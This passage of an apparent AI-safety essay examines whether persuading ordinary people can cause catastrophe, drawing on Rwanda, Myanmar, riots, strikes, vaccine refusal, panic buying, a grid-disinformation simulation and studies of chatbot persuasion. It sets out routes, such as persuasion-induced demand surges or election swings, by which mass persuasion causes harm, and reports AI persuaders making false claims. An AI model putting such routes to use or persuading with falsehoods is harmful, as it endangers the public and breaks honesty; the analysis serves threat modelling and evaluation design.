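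The two studies are closer than they first appear. Some 15 per cent of the prisoners said that radio had led them to take part, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10 per cent of participation to it. These prisoners were also more likely to have been leaders, which fits the larger effect on militias, though Straus notes that they may have been the most extreme people to begin with. Straus calls the effect of radio "marginal but real", and he held much the same view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study. Radio may be a marginal explanation of the genocide even if, as Yanagizawa-Drott estimates, it led 51,000 people to take part.

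Another objection is that radio reception is a poor measure of who was listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that people in the region carried radios to the fields, gathered where the signal was good and passed on what they heard. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told his neighbors the news.

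This criticism of the measurement is fair, but it doesn't obviously mean the effect was smaller. If villages behind a hill heard the broadcasts anyway, then Yanagizawa-Drott was comparing listeners with other listeners, and his method would tend to underestimate RTLM's effect. He could have overestimated it only if the measurement error were related to the violence for some other reason, such as where in the hills people chose to live.

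Danning also tested whether a village's radio reception helps to predict its violence. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's full model picks the more violent one 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent without the RTLM data. That is a reason for caution, but a real cause can add little to a prediction when villages differ in many other ways. Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole districts instead of villages and found no link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing, though in earlier work she had found that killing began sooner in districts with more coverage.

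Danning did this research as an employee of an American free-speech organization, which has an interest in the question, but he published his data so that others can check it. Yanagizawa-Drott, who had given him the original data, does not appear to have published a reply. The estimate of 10 per cent remains the best available, but it is less certain than such a precise figure implies.

### Soldiers, officials and rosters

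Even if the estimate is right, nine tenths of the participation needs another explanation. Human Rights Watch's *The Organization*, a chapter of its 1999 history of the genocide, describes a campaign the government ran through the army, the political parties and the civil service. Soldiers and police started the killing in the capital, Kigali, within hours and organized all the large massacres elsewhere. The party militias had about 2,000 trained members in Kigali at the start and grew to 20,000 to 30,000 nationwide.

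These men were too few to find and kill so many people within weeks, so local officials recruited other people. Rwandan mayors, who were used to calling people out for vaccination campaigns and communal labor, sent subordinates from house to house to sign up all the adult men, and posted rosters for roadblocks and patrols. One written order about three captured girls has a postscript in which a man asks to be excused from his patrol because he is very tired.

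The officials could identify Tutsi from identity cards, which stated each person's ethnic group, and population registers showed how many Tutsi lived in each district. Well before 1994, according to Human Rights Watch, officials had also been listing people they suspected of joining the Tutsi rebels. During the genocide they recorded the dead and sometimes insisted on seeing a body. People who refused to take part risked having their houses burned down or being killed. Those who joined in could expect beer, cash, looted goods and, in a crowded farming country, their victims' land.

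Some of the preparation went back years. Villagers had to do community work every Saturday, and politicians used these meetings for propaganda. Rain kept people away, and *Preparing for Genocide*, an economic study, finds that each additional rainy Saturday beforehand lowered civilian participation in the genocide by 5 per cent.

The organizers had guns, access to the registers and command over soldiers and officials. These are all special means, which the farmer at the roadblock usually lacked. So it matters how many farmers would have killed without the organizers.

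### What the armed groups added

The best attempt to answer this again relies on a natural accident, in this case chance differences in rainfall. The government sent soldiers and militiamen around the country in trucks and buses, which had to leave the main roads and use dirt tracks to reach most villages. Heavy rain made the tracks hard to drive on, especially the long ones. *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (Rogall 2015) compares villages by how much rain fell on the tracks leading to them during the genocide, after allowing for their distance from the main road and their usual weather.

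Fewer armed men reached villages where the access tracks were wet, and fewer civilians in those villages took part in the killing. Rogall estimates that each additional armed man from outside led to 7.3 more civilian perpetrators. There were about 50,000 such men, so on this estimate they and the civilians they mobilized numbered about 415,000, or some 83 per cent of all perpetrators.

That last step is a large extrapolation. Rain changed how many militiamen reached a village, but there was no Rwanda without militiamen to compare with. Even the remaining sixth would have lived under a government that encouraged the killing. Still, other evidence points the same way. In the commune of Maraba, the killing began almost two weeks after the president's death and one day after his successor visited. Within four days, most of the local Tutsi were dead. RTLM had been on the air throughout, though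 reception in Maraba was poor. In late April, a medical assistant organizing attacks in another commune wrote to a politician that the Tutsi there had proved too strong for civilians armed with bows, and asked for police.

Rogall's study also contains evidence against the special-means claim. In most villages the armed men didn't have to force anyone. They gave orders, organized the civilians and showed them what to do, and people followed. He finds signs that they had to use force in only about 9 per cent of villages, where many Hutus and Tutsis had married each other. *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, adds that villagers who resisted would probably have overwhelmed the armed groups. The organizers therefore needed the consent of ordinary people, which persuasion can produce.

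Rogall also reports that the armed men had to be physically present, and that radio propaganda could not make up for their absence. A persuader without soldiers therefore probably couldn't have caused the genocide, but could have made it worse. The 51,000 participants whom Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM didn't need special means of their own, because the government had already supplied them. An AI system that did the same for such a government could add thousands of deaths by persuading only ordinary people. A developer who asks only what the persuaded people could do by themselves would miss this risk.

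### Online hatred and an army in Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières surveyed refugees in the camps and estimated that at least 6,700 people died from violence in the first month, 69 per cent of them by gunshot.

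Hatred of the Rohingya had spread on Facebook for years, and for many people in Myanmar Facebook was practically the whole internet. United Nations investigators criticized the company's slow response, and Facebook later admitted it hadn't done enough. But much of the material came from the army. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run Facebook pages about pop stars and other subjects and used them to spread false stories about Muslims.

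Propaganda may have helped the army by making the campaign popular, and some local civilians joined in the attacks. Nobody has an estimate for Facebook like the one for RTLM, so its share of the deaths is unknown. Earlier riots in Mandalay, in July 2014, give some idea of what an online rumour did without an army. A false accusation of rape against Muslim men spread on Facebook and set off the riots, and two people died before a curfew ended the violence.

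Better communications don't always make violence more likely, either. One study that Danning cites found less violent conflict in the parts of Myanmar where more people had mobile phones.

### Rumours in India and England

In 2017 and 2018, messages on WhatsApp warned people across India that gangs were coming to kidnap their children. Some included a video of a boy being snatched from the street. The video came from a Pakistani child-safety campaign, but someone had cut off the ending that explained this. Villagers attacked strangers they took for kidnappers. In July 2018, a crowd in Rainpada, Maharashtra, beat five men to death. The data-journalism site IndiaSpend counted 33 deaths in 69 attacks over 18 months.

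No army or militia took part, and the crowds needed no unusual weapons, so this case is much closer than Rwanda to what premise 3 of the special-means claim is about. But very few people died for a country of 1.3 billion with about 200 million WhatsApp users. In Rwanda, at least 5,000 people died on an average day.

One likely reason is that the rumour was about strangers passing through, so once they were dead or gone, the crowd had nobody left to attack. It had no roster for the next day and no list of targets in the next village. The same message set off separate, small killings in many places, so the harm grew roughly in proportion to the number of crowds.

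In England the rumour followed a real crime. On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. People on social media gave him a false, Muslim-sounding name and said he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat. He was born in Wales. Posts speculating about his religion and origins had tens of millions of views within about a day. On the evening of July 30 a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport, and over the following week riots broke out in more than twenty towns and cities.

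The rioters injured hundreds of police officers, but nobody died, partly by luck. Outside Rotherham, a crowd started a fire at the entrance of a hotel with more than 200 asylum seekers inside. If the building had burned down, a few hundred rioters without special means could have killed more than 100 people, the threshold Barrett and colleagues use for severe harm.

The police acted as the buffer here, deploying thousands of riot-trained officers and arresting more than a thousand people. Courts sentenced the first rioters within days. Granovetter's model suggests that speed mattered because people who might have joined a riot could see others going to prison for it. On August 7, when the police expected the worst night yet, thousands of people came out to oppose the rioters, and few rioters appeared.

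### Measuring social media's effect on hate crime

Individual riots can't show how much violence social media adds, because we can't observe the same town without it. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz looked for a comparison in Germany. They collected data on more than 3,000 attacks on refugees between 2015 and early 2017, from vandalism to arson and assault. They measured online hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. One of their measures of local Facebook use was the number of people in each town who followed the page of the chocolate spread Nutella, which has no obvious connection with politics.

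In weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. These towns might, for example, just have reacted more strongly to the news, so Müller and Schwarz looked at local internet and Facebook outages. The link between posts and attacks disappeared during these outages. Their estimates imply that about an eighth of the attacks would not have happened without the posts.

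Müller and Schwarz found a similar pattern in the United States. Anti-Muslim hate crimes rose after Donald Trump began his first presidential campaign, and they rose more in counties where more people used Twitter. Each additional standard deviation of Twitter use went with a 38 per cent larger increase. To separate Twitter's effect from other differences between counties, they relied on the fact that people in some places happened to join early, after a 2007 festival in Texas made the site popular.

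The shares attributed to words were similar, an eighth of the attacks in Germany and a tenth of participation in Rwanda, but the results were very different. Germany had a few hundred additional attacks in two years, most of them without deaths. Words seem to have increased whatever violence was already possible. Two other studies that Danning summarizes support this. Nazi radio made Germans more likely to denounce Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism and less likely in places without one. Broadband increased racial hate crimes in the United States only where racism was already more common.

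### AI-made content

AI-made images circulated during the English riots. One popular picture showed men in Muslim dress waving knives outside Parliament. But the false name was text that anyone could have typed, and the riots would probably have started without the pictures.

In Indonesia, a fake was more closely connected to an attack. In August 2025, a video appeared to show the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, calling teachers a burden on the state. Her ministry said the video was a deepfake in which AI had altered her words. Less than two weeks later, during large protests over politicians' pay, looters ransacked her house. At least ten people died in the wider unrest.

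Those deaths should not be attributed to the video. The protests began over generous housing allowances for members of parliament, and turned violent after a police vehicle ran over and killed a young delivery driver. Looters also attacked the homes of several politicians who had not been the subject of a deepfake. The video may have helped make the minister a target, but nobody has shown that she would have been safe without it.

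### How far crowds have gone without an army

Death tolls can be higher than the small ones in India and England. After the earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama in September 1923, a rumour spread that Koreans were setting fires and poisoning wells. Residents formed thousands of vigilante groups, armed themselves with bamboo spears, swords and tools, and stopped people on the street to test their accents. Estimates of the number of Koreans they killed range from a few hundred to more than 6,000.

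The higher estimates would make this a catastrophe by the thousands-of-deaths standard that Clymer and colleagues mention. Of the cases in which a rumour led crowds of civilians to kill deliberately, this one probably comes closest to refuting premise 3. But the Japanese state was also involved. Police and officials gave the rumour authority by repeating it, and soldiers killed Koreans too. Many of the vigilante groups grew out of existing associations of army reservists and firemen. It is impossible to say how many people the residents would have killed without the state's involvement and these associations.

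A crowd can also kill without meaning to. On August 31, 2005, hundreds of thousands of Shia pilgrims were walking to a shrine in Baghdad when a rumour spread on a packed bridge that a suicide bomber was among them. More than 900 people died, crushed in the rush or drowned in the river. They had only tried to get away, which is an ordinary act. If the threshold for a catastrophe is 100 deaths, this makes premise 3 false. But a persuader would have to find a crowd that dense and frightened, and the size of the crowd limits the harm.

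It is hard to find a case with more than 10,000 deaths that didn't involve armed groups, though the groups need not belong to a strong state. Ahram (2014), in *The Role of State Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, observes that recent genocides have taken place where states were too weak to govern effectively. Hundreds of thousands of people died during the partition of British India in 1947. The colonial government was collapsing, and armed bands, some of which included former soldiers, did much of the killing in the Punjab without needing a government to send them.

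## What harm can follow from votes, strikes, refusals and sudden surges in demand?

The organizers of the Rwandan genocide already ran the government when they called on ordinary people to help. But ordinary people can also vote dangerous men into government. Marking a ballot hurts nobody, but the winner of an election gains command over soldiers, police and officials, which none of his voters had.

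### Votes as a transfer of power

In Germany the Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, when it became the largest party in parliament. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares the party's support in places with more and less access to radio. While the democratic government used the radio for political news favorable to itself, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with more access. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and for the five weeks before the last competitive election the radio carried campaign broadcasts for him. In that election the Nazi vote grew faster in places with more access.

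The reversal is the most convincing part of the study. If radio listeners had simply been people who disliked the Nazis, they would hardly have changed within five weeks, so the content of the broadcasts probably mattered. But radio explains only a small part of the party's rise. The party made its largest gains before 1933, when the broadcasts were hurting it. Its vote share then rose from 33.1 per cent in November 1932 to 43.9 per cent in March 1933, but in the last weeks before the March election stormtroopers were also attacking its opponents and the police were arresting Communists.

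Votes alone did not make Hitler a dictator. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on the advice of a few conservative politicians, after an election in which the Nazi party had lost two million votes. Parliament then gave him the power to make laws without it, while the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding. Hindenburg, his advisers and the police all had powers or influence that ordinary people lack. But the votes still mattered, because Hindenburg would be very unlikely to have considered Hitler if the party had still had only the 2.6 per cent of the vote it won in 1928.

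Very few votes sometimes decide an election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and the American presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 269 of his voters there had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won. That is about one Florida voter in 22,000, and in experiments AI chatbots have changed the stated preferences of a far larger share of participants. But a persuader could not have known beforehand that Florida would be so close, and would have had to work in several states where the race looked tight. Rival campaigns would have been trying to persuade the same people.

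It is also hard to say how much harm an election result causes. In 2003 Bush ordered the invasion of Iraq, and well over 100,000 people died in the war that followed. Nobody knows whether Gore would have done the same, and voters in 2000 could not have known they were deciding whether to invade Iraq.

But suppose a campaign does win an election for someone who then uses the army against his own people. One could say that ordinary acts were enough, because the voters never had special means themselves and used only their ballots to give them to someone else. One could reply that the harm still depended on special means, because an official had to give the order and soldiers had to obey it. Premise 3 of the special-means claim would then still hold, since people without special means did not cause the deaths by themselves.

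Even if this defense keeps the premise true, it doesn't support the conclusion that persuading people who lack special means opens no new route to catastrophe. If voters can be persuaded to elect someone who already wants to do harm, nobody has to persuade an official to do it. Tests of whether a system can talk ministers or generals into extreme acts would miss this route. It does require a harmful candidate whom many people would consider voting for. Courts, parliaments and the next election may also restrain him, though in Germany those restraints failed within two months.

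### Refusing to work

A government also needs people to carry out its orders. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory on this in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler depends on other people's labor and skills to collect taxes, run the railways and guard the prisons, and even his power to punish depends on willing police officers. Fear makes many people obey, but Sharp regarded obedience as a choice, and argued that a ruler has no power left if enough people stop obeying.

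Events in Germany in March 1920 fit the theory well. After right-wing troops seized Berlin, some 12 million workers went on strike and many civil servants refused to work for the new rulers. The coup collapsed within days.

Sharp wanted to help people resist dictators, but elected governments depend on cooperation too. Critics such as the social scientist Brian Martin have objected that Sharp divides society too simply into a ruler and his subjects. Some subjects' cooperation matters far more than others', as a 1974 strike in Northern Ireland illustrates.

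Most Protestants in Northern Ireland wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, while many Catholics wanted a united Ireland. In January 1974 politicians from both communities began to govern together in an Executive. Many Protestants objected to this, and even more to a planned council that would link Northern Ireland with the Irish Republic. On May 14 a little-known group called the Ulster Workers' Council announced a general strike against these arrangements.

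According to *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994), an overwhelming majority of people ignored the strike and went to work the next morning. Harry Murray, one of the leaders, thought his wife was joking when she asked him that morning why he was not at work. At the Belfast shipyard where he was a shop steward, so few men came to the first strike meeting that the organizers abandoned it.

But the council did have supporters in the power stations, who had cut output to 60 per cent by lunchtime on the first day. Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* records that by the sixth day output was down to about a third of normal. Factories without electricity sent their workers home, petrol pumps stopped for much of the day, and farmers had to pour away milk. Anderson therefore calls the result "a lock-out, not a strike".

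Hume (1974), the minister responsible for electricity, also told the assembly at the time that there was clear evidence that many people were willing to work but had no power or were afraid to go. Two days later he warned that hospitals, food supplies, water and sewerage all depended on oil. The strikers were also blocking oil deliveries. Another member in that debate pointed out that there was rarely any sign of a strike west of the River Bann. People there still went short of oil and other essentials.

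A few power workers thus had more effect than thousands of shipbuilders. By the measure used for bank runs, each power worker had a much larger stake, and they were also hard to replace. The army told the Executive that it could not run the power stations on its own. Merlyn Rees, the British minister for Northern Ireland, later told parliament that soldiers could have maintained some services only if the managers had cooperated, and the managers had not (Hansard, 1974).

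Many people also stopped work out of fear. The Ulster Defence Association, a Protestant paramilitary group with about 6,000 members, helped to close workplaces and block roads. In the port of Larne, men in combat jackets carried clubs to make sure shops shut. At one Belfast engineering works, a strike leader walked between the machines shaking his fist, and many of the workers soon left. At the shipyard, rumours spread that any cars still parked there later in the day would be burned. Near Ballymena, extremists shot dead a Catholic pub owner and his brother on an evening when others were wrecking pubs that had stayed open.

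Support for the strike also grew, so threats alone don't explain its success. When trade union leaders organized a march back to work on the seventh day, only about 200 people joined it. Four days later the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, spoke on television of people "sponging" on Britain, and some Protestants wore pieces of sponge in their lapels to show support for the strikers. Melaugh considers five years of growing alienation among Protestants the most important reason for the strike's success, ahead of its support in key industries.

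On May 28 the Executive's leader resigned and the Executive collapsed. London took over the government of Northern Ireland, which did not have another power-sharing administration until 1999. Rees quoted an estimate that the strike had cost £225 million, which is more than £2 billion in today's money. That exceeds Barrett and colleagues' threshold of $1 billion for severe harm but not Karnofsky's $10 billion.

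Three years later some of the same people tried again. They wanted a tougher policy against the Irish Republican Army and a return to majority rule. Lynn reports in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)* that the police received about 1,000 complaints of intimidation in the first three days. But the workers at Ballylumford power station, which supplied about two thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity, refused to shut it down. Factories stayed open, and the organizers gave up after less than two weeks.

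The power workers may not have decided the outcome of both strikes, because other things had also changed by 1977. Lynn and Melaugh, in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*, note that the government was better prepared and that Protestants no longer feared that Britain was about to leave. The government had flown in 1,200 extra soldiers before the strike began. Phoenix, in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*, reports from government papers that officials at the time mainly blamed the lack of a single clear aim that could unite the Protestant side. The power workers had said they would strike only if other industries clearly did, so their refusal was partly a result of the strike's weakness as well as a cause of it.

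### Is an essential job a special means?

Staying at home is an ordinary act, but it can cause a blackout when the people staying at home are the engineers who run the power stations. The 1974 strike doesn't refute premise 3, because the power workers had rare expertise and privileged access, and the paramilitaries had weapons.

This answer may also cover tanker drivers, nurses, sewage workers and the people who deliver food, since a city depends on them too. In 2020 Britain's statistics office estimated that 10.6 million people, a third of the workforce, worked in occupations and industries that the government treated as essential during the pandemic. If all of them have special means, it is no longer true that the great majority of people lack such means, and a developer can't rule out this route by testing whether a system can persuade a few powerful individuals.

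One could say that a worker has special means only if no one can replace them. A hospital can replace one nurse for a day, so a single absent nurse has no special means, but it can't replace half of its nurses. The harm from a walkout that large would depend on numbers, as it does in a bank run. But a persuader would need many people in the same occupation to refuse at once. Nurses know what their absence would do to patients, and hospital strikers commonly keep emergency care going. The strike organizers in Belfast also promised to maintain essential services and issued permits for petrol, though near the end they threatened to withdraw this help.

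### Refusing a vaccine

Anyone can refuse a vaccine, and the refusal can hurt other people because an infected person passes on the disease. A bank run grows because people copy each other, but a disease can also reach people who never heard the persuader's message and would have rejected it.

Immunity in the rest of the population is the buffer. If one infected person would infect R others when nobody is immune, an outbreak can't keep growing once the immune share of the population is above

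1 − 1 ÷ R

One polio case is often estimated to infect about six other people when nobody is immune, so roughly 83 per cent of people have to be immune to stop the disease from spreading. If the vaccine worked perfectly, up to 17 per cent could refuse it before polio could keep spreading. If only 70 per cent were immune, each case would lead to 1.8 more on average, and the disease would spread until too few people were left to infect or vaccinators caught up.

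In northern Nigeria in 2003, only about 4 per cent of children received all their routine vaccinations, according to *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013). That summer a rumour spread that Western countries had contaminated the polio vaccine with HIV and with substances that would make girls infertile. A prominent doctor and religious leader in the state of Kano, Datti Ahmed, endorsed the rumour. Five northern states suspended polio vaccination, and Kano kept it suspended for about a year.

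People had some reason for distrust. In 1996 the American company Pfizer had tested a new antibiotic on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic. Eleven of the 200 children died, six of whom had received the standard treatment instead, and families later accused the company of running the trial without their informed consent. Free polio drops also looked suspicious in a region where many parents could not get basic medicines for diseases that worried them more.

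Nigeria's polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. Between 2002 and 2005, 21 countries that had been free of polio imported cases, mostly from Nigeria (*Resurgence of wild poliovirus type 1 transmission and consequences of importation*, 2006). Estimates of the number of people paralyzed vary. Jegede (2007), in *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?*, mentions more than 1,500 children, while Healio (2009) puts the total from Nigerian strains at more than 5,000 cases by 2006. The two figures may cover different countries and years. Not all of these cases were due to the boycott, because polio was already circulating in Nigeria before it began. Ghinai and colleagues put the cost of responding to the outbreaks at over $500 million.

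Polio kills perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the people it paralyzes, so the death toll was probably in the hundreds at most. The cases of paralysis alone could meet Barrett and colleagues' standard of thousands of casualties, if the whole boycott counts as a single incident.

But Kano's parents didn't stop the campaign by themselves. Jegede explains that Nigerian states control basic health care, so Kano's government was able to halt a program that the national government had planned. The governor also had political reasons to defy the president, and he owed part of his election victory to Ahmed's organization. When Catholic bishops in Kenya called for a similar boycott in 2015, it failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* attributes the difference to northern Nigeria's history, including the Pfizer trial and the low use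 of modern health services. It presumably also mattered that the bishops could only ask people to refuse.

The Nigerian boycott ended after officials let local leaders choose a vaccine supplier they trusted, in mostly Muslim Indonesia, and the governor had his own daughter vaccinated in public. Many parents remained unconvinced, and refusals continued without a governor's order. The CDC, the American public health agency, reported that limited acceptance and practical problems kept vaccination low even after the campaigns restarted.

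### Deaths from COVID-19 among the unvaccinated

Far more people died in the United States, without any state government having to suspend vaccination. By the end of May 2021, any American adult could easily get a COVID-19 vaccine. Jia, Hanage and colleagues (2023) estimated how many deaths vaccination would have prevented among unvaccinated adults in *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States*.

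For each week and age group, the researchers subtracted the death rate among vaccinated people from the rate among the unvaccinated, then multiplied the difference by the number of unvaccinated people. If 20 in every 100,000 unvaccinated people died in a given week and 2 in every 100,000 vaccinated people, vaccination would have prevented 18 deaths for every 100,000 unvaccinated people. The researchers did this for 30 states and cities with 68 per cent of the American population, then scaled the result up to the whole country. They estimated that vaccination would have prevented about 232,000 deaths between May 30, 2021, and September 3, 2022, with a range of 214,000 to 250,000. Almost 60 per cent of these deaths were among people 65 or older.

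That range accounts only for chance. Unvaccinated people may have differed from vaccinated people in health, caution or earlier infections, and Jia and colleagues didn't have the data to adjust for this. They also left out the infections that vaccination would have prevented by reducing transmission. A previous study they cite estimated 319,000 deaths over a period that began five months earlier. Both estimates amount to roughly 20,000 deaths a month for most of the time they cover.

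This may be the largest death toll attributable to an ordinary refusal. But the special-means claim depends on how many of these people had been persuaded not to get vaccinated, which Jia and colleagues don't address. Some people went unvaccinated because they had already had COVID-19 and thought they were safe. Others had distrusted the government since long before the pandemic, could not take time off work, or never got around to it.

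The best evidence on persuasion here comes from a study of Facebook that Jennifer Allen and two colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They ran experiments to measure how much different headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, and combined the results with data on how many people had seen such stories. They estimated that posts casting doubt on the vaccines lowered American Facebook users' intention to get vaccinated by an average of about 2.3 percentage points. Most of the effect came from stories that were misleading but not flatly false, such as a newspaper report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Posts that fact-checkers had marked as false accounted for very little of it.

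If a fifth of adults were unvaccinated, 2.3 percentage points would be about a ninth of them, and a ninth of 232,000 deaths is roughly 26,000. The true number could be much lower, because people often don't do what they intend, and because older people, who were most at risk, were also the most likely to get vaccinated. Messages outside Facebook could make it higher. But it seems unlikely that the toll was under 1,000, the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, since persuasion would then have to account for less than half of one per cent of the deaths.

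The virus killed these people, and a persuader can't create a pandemic without special means, as someone defending premise 3 could point out. But the persuader can wait for one, just as he can wait for a fragile market. It is also easier to tell what the refusals added than it is with a market crash, because vaccinated people of the same age were dying at a much lower rate in the same week.

A better reply is that most of the dead were the people who refused, and they risked their own lives. Some writers may not want to count this as the same kind of harm as an attack. But the thresholds safety researchers have proposed are numbers of deaths, with no exception for people who die because they believed something false. A developer who wants such an exception would have to defend it in the safety case.

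### Buying too much at once

Before the Ulster strike, its leaders tried to start a panic. Anderson recounts that three of them went to the BBC in Belfast to advise housewives to store food because massive shortages were coming. The journalists had barely heard of them and refused to listen. A rush to the shops could itself have caused the shortages.

A rush to buy fuel emptied many petrol stations in Britain in September 2021. BP had told the government that a shortage of lorry drivers would force it to cut deliveries and close a few stations, and the news got out on September 23. Drivers hurried to fill their tanks. Three days later, an association representing nearly 5,500 of the country's roughly 8,000 stations said that about two thirds of its members had run out. The country had enough fuel overall, as ministers kept saying, but that didn't help drivers who could see that the pumps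 near them were closed.

Petrol stations can run dry with very little hoarding. In a hypothetical town with 5,000 cars, each driver buys 40 litres every ten days, so on an ordinary day 500 drivers buy 20,000 litres. The stations hold 60,000 litres. One morning, after a rumour, 2,500 other drivers with half-full tanks decide to add 20 litres each. Demand that day rises to 70,000 litres and the stations run dry, although nobody has bought more than a tankful. Drivers who ignored the rumour now have good reason to look for fuel elsewhere.

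Panic buying also limits itself, because drivers with full tanks stay away for longer. Deliveries then have to make up only 50,000 litres, or two and a half days' normal sales. In Britain, soldiers began driving tankers on October 4, and the queues were gone within a few weeks. Some care workers and other essential staff struggled to get to work, but the harm was far below any threshold for a catastrophe.

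A power grid has to supply electricity at the moment people use it, so a sudden surge in demand can overload it. In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020) simulated what would happen in London if false messages led many households to use more electricity at the same time. When the grid was already heavily loaded, the blackout ranged from small to citywide, depending on how many people complied. With more spare capacity, the same response cut power to only a small share of customers.

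To estimate how many people would comply, Raman and colleagues surveyed 5,124 people online and simulated how they might pass the message on to friends. In the simulations, between 3 and 27 per cent of the population complied, depending on the assumptions. This wide range reflects the limits of such a survey, because people said how likely they were to act and the researchers had to guess how to turn these answers into real behavior. In reality, an electricity company could also warn its customers, and grid operators can deliberately cut off some areas to protect the rest.

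The study is still a problem for premise 3, because turning on an appliance is about as ordinary as an act can be. People can do it without being angry, frightened or willing to hurt anyone, and without knowing that others are doing the same. A persuader would therefore not need the common knowledge that starts a riot or a bank run.

The blackout that hit the northeastern United States and part of Canada in August 2003 gives some idea of how bad such a blackout could be. It happened because power lines touched overgrown trees and a software fault kept operators from noticing in time, so persuasion played no part. About 50 million people lost power, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. One study found about 90 additional deaths in New York City. A blackout on that scale caused by false messages would be severe harm by Barrett and colleagues'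 standard, but even the $10 billion estimate would only just reach Karnofsky's lower figure.

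## How many people can an AI system get to act?

Most research on AI persuasion, like the survey behind the London blackout simulations, measures what people think or say, but runs, strikes and blackouts depend on what they do.

Suppose a chatbot tells a saver that her bank is in trouble. She may come to believe it, which is a changed attitude. She may tell a researcher that she will move her money, which is a stated intention. She may move £1 that the researcher gave her, which is an act in an experiment. Or she may break a fixed-term deposit and lose a year's earnings on it, which is an act in ordinary life against her own interest.

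A change in people's beliefs is weak evidence that they will intend to act, and an intention is weak evidence that they will act. A person can decide that factory farming is wrong and still buy bacon. People who intend to act may forget, or find it harder than they expected. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behavior. Even action in an experiment is weak evidence of what people would do outside it, because researchers pay people to listen and give them an easy way to act. Nobody can properly test whether people could be persuaded to seriously harm themselves, because no ethics board would allow the experiment.

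Results can also differ by measure. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with earlier AI systems, in which AI did as well as humans at changing attitudes and actual behavior but worse at changing intentions.

### Changing opinions

The largest study of opinions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. The researchers had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model used without special training, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a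 200-word message from the same model, so results from chatbots overstate what a mass mailing could do. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

There was little sign that AI finds each person's weak spot, which many people fear it will do. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked much better, though the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

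People are harder to persuade when they already have firm views. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by only 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of this gain remained a month later. Even 2 to 3 points is more than political advertising usually achieves. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where most voters presumably had weaker views, the effect was above 10 points. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put some of them on guard.

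Skilled humans are a harder comparison than advertising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, three of them about British policy issues, in which AI systems or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 132 random crowd workers and 87 of the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 others. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. All except the random crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

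| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far they had moved the other person in each of their conversations, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they did about one point better, which could have been chance.

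The coached debaters tied with the AI when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI normally produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants who were told a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

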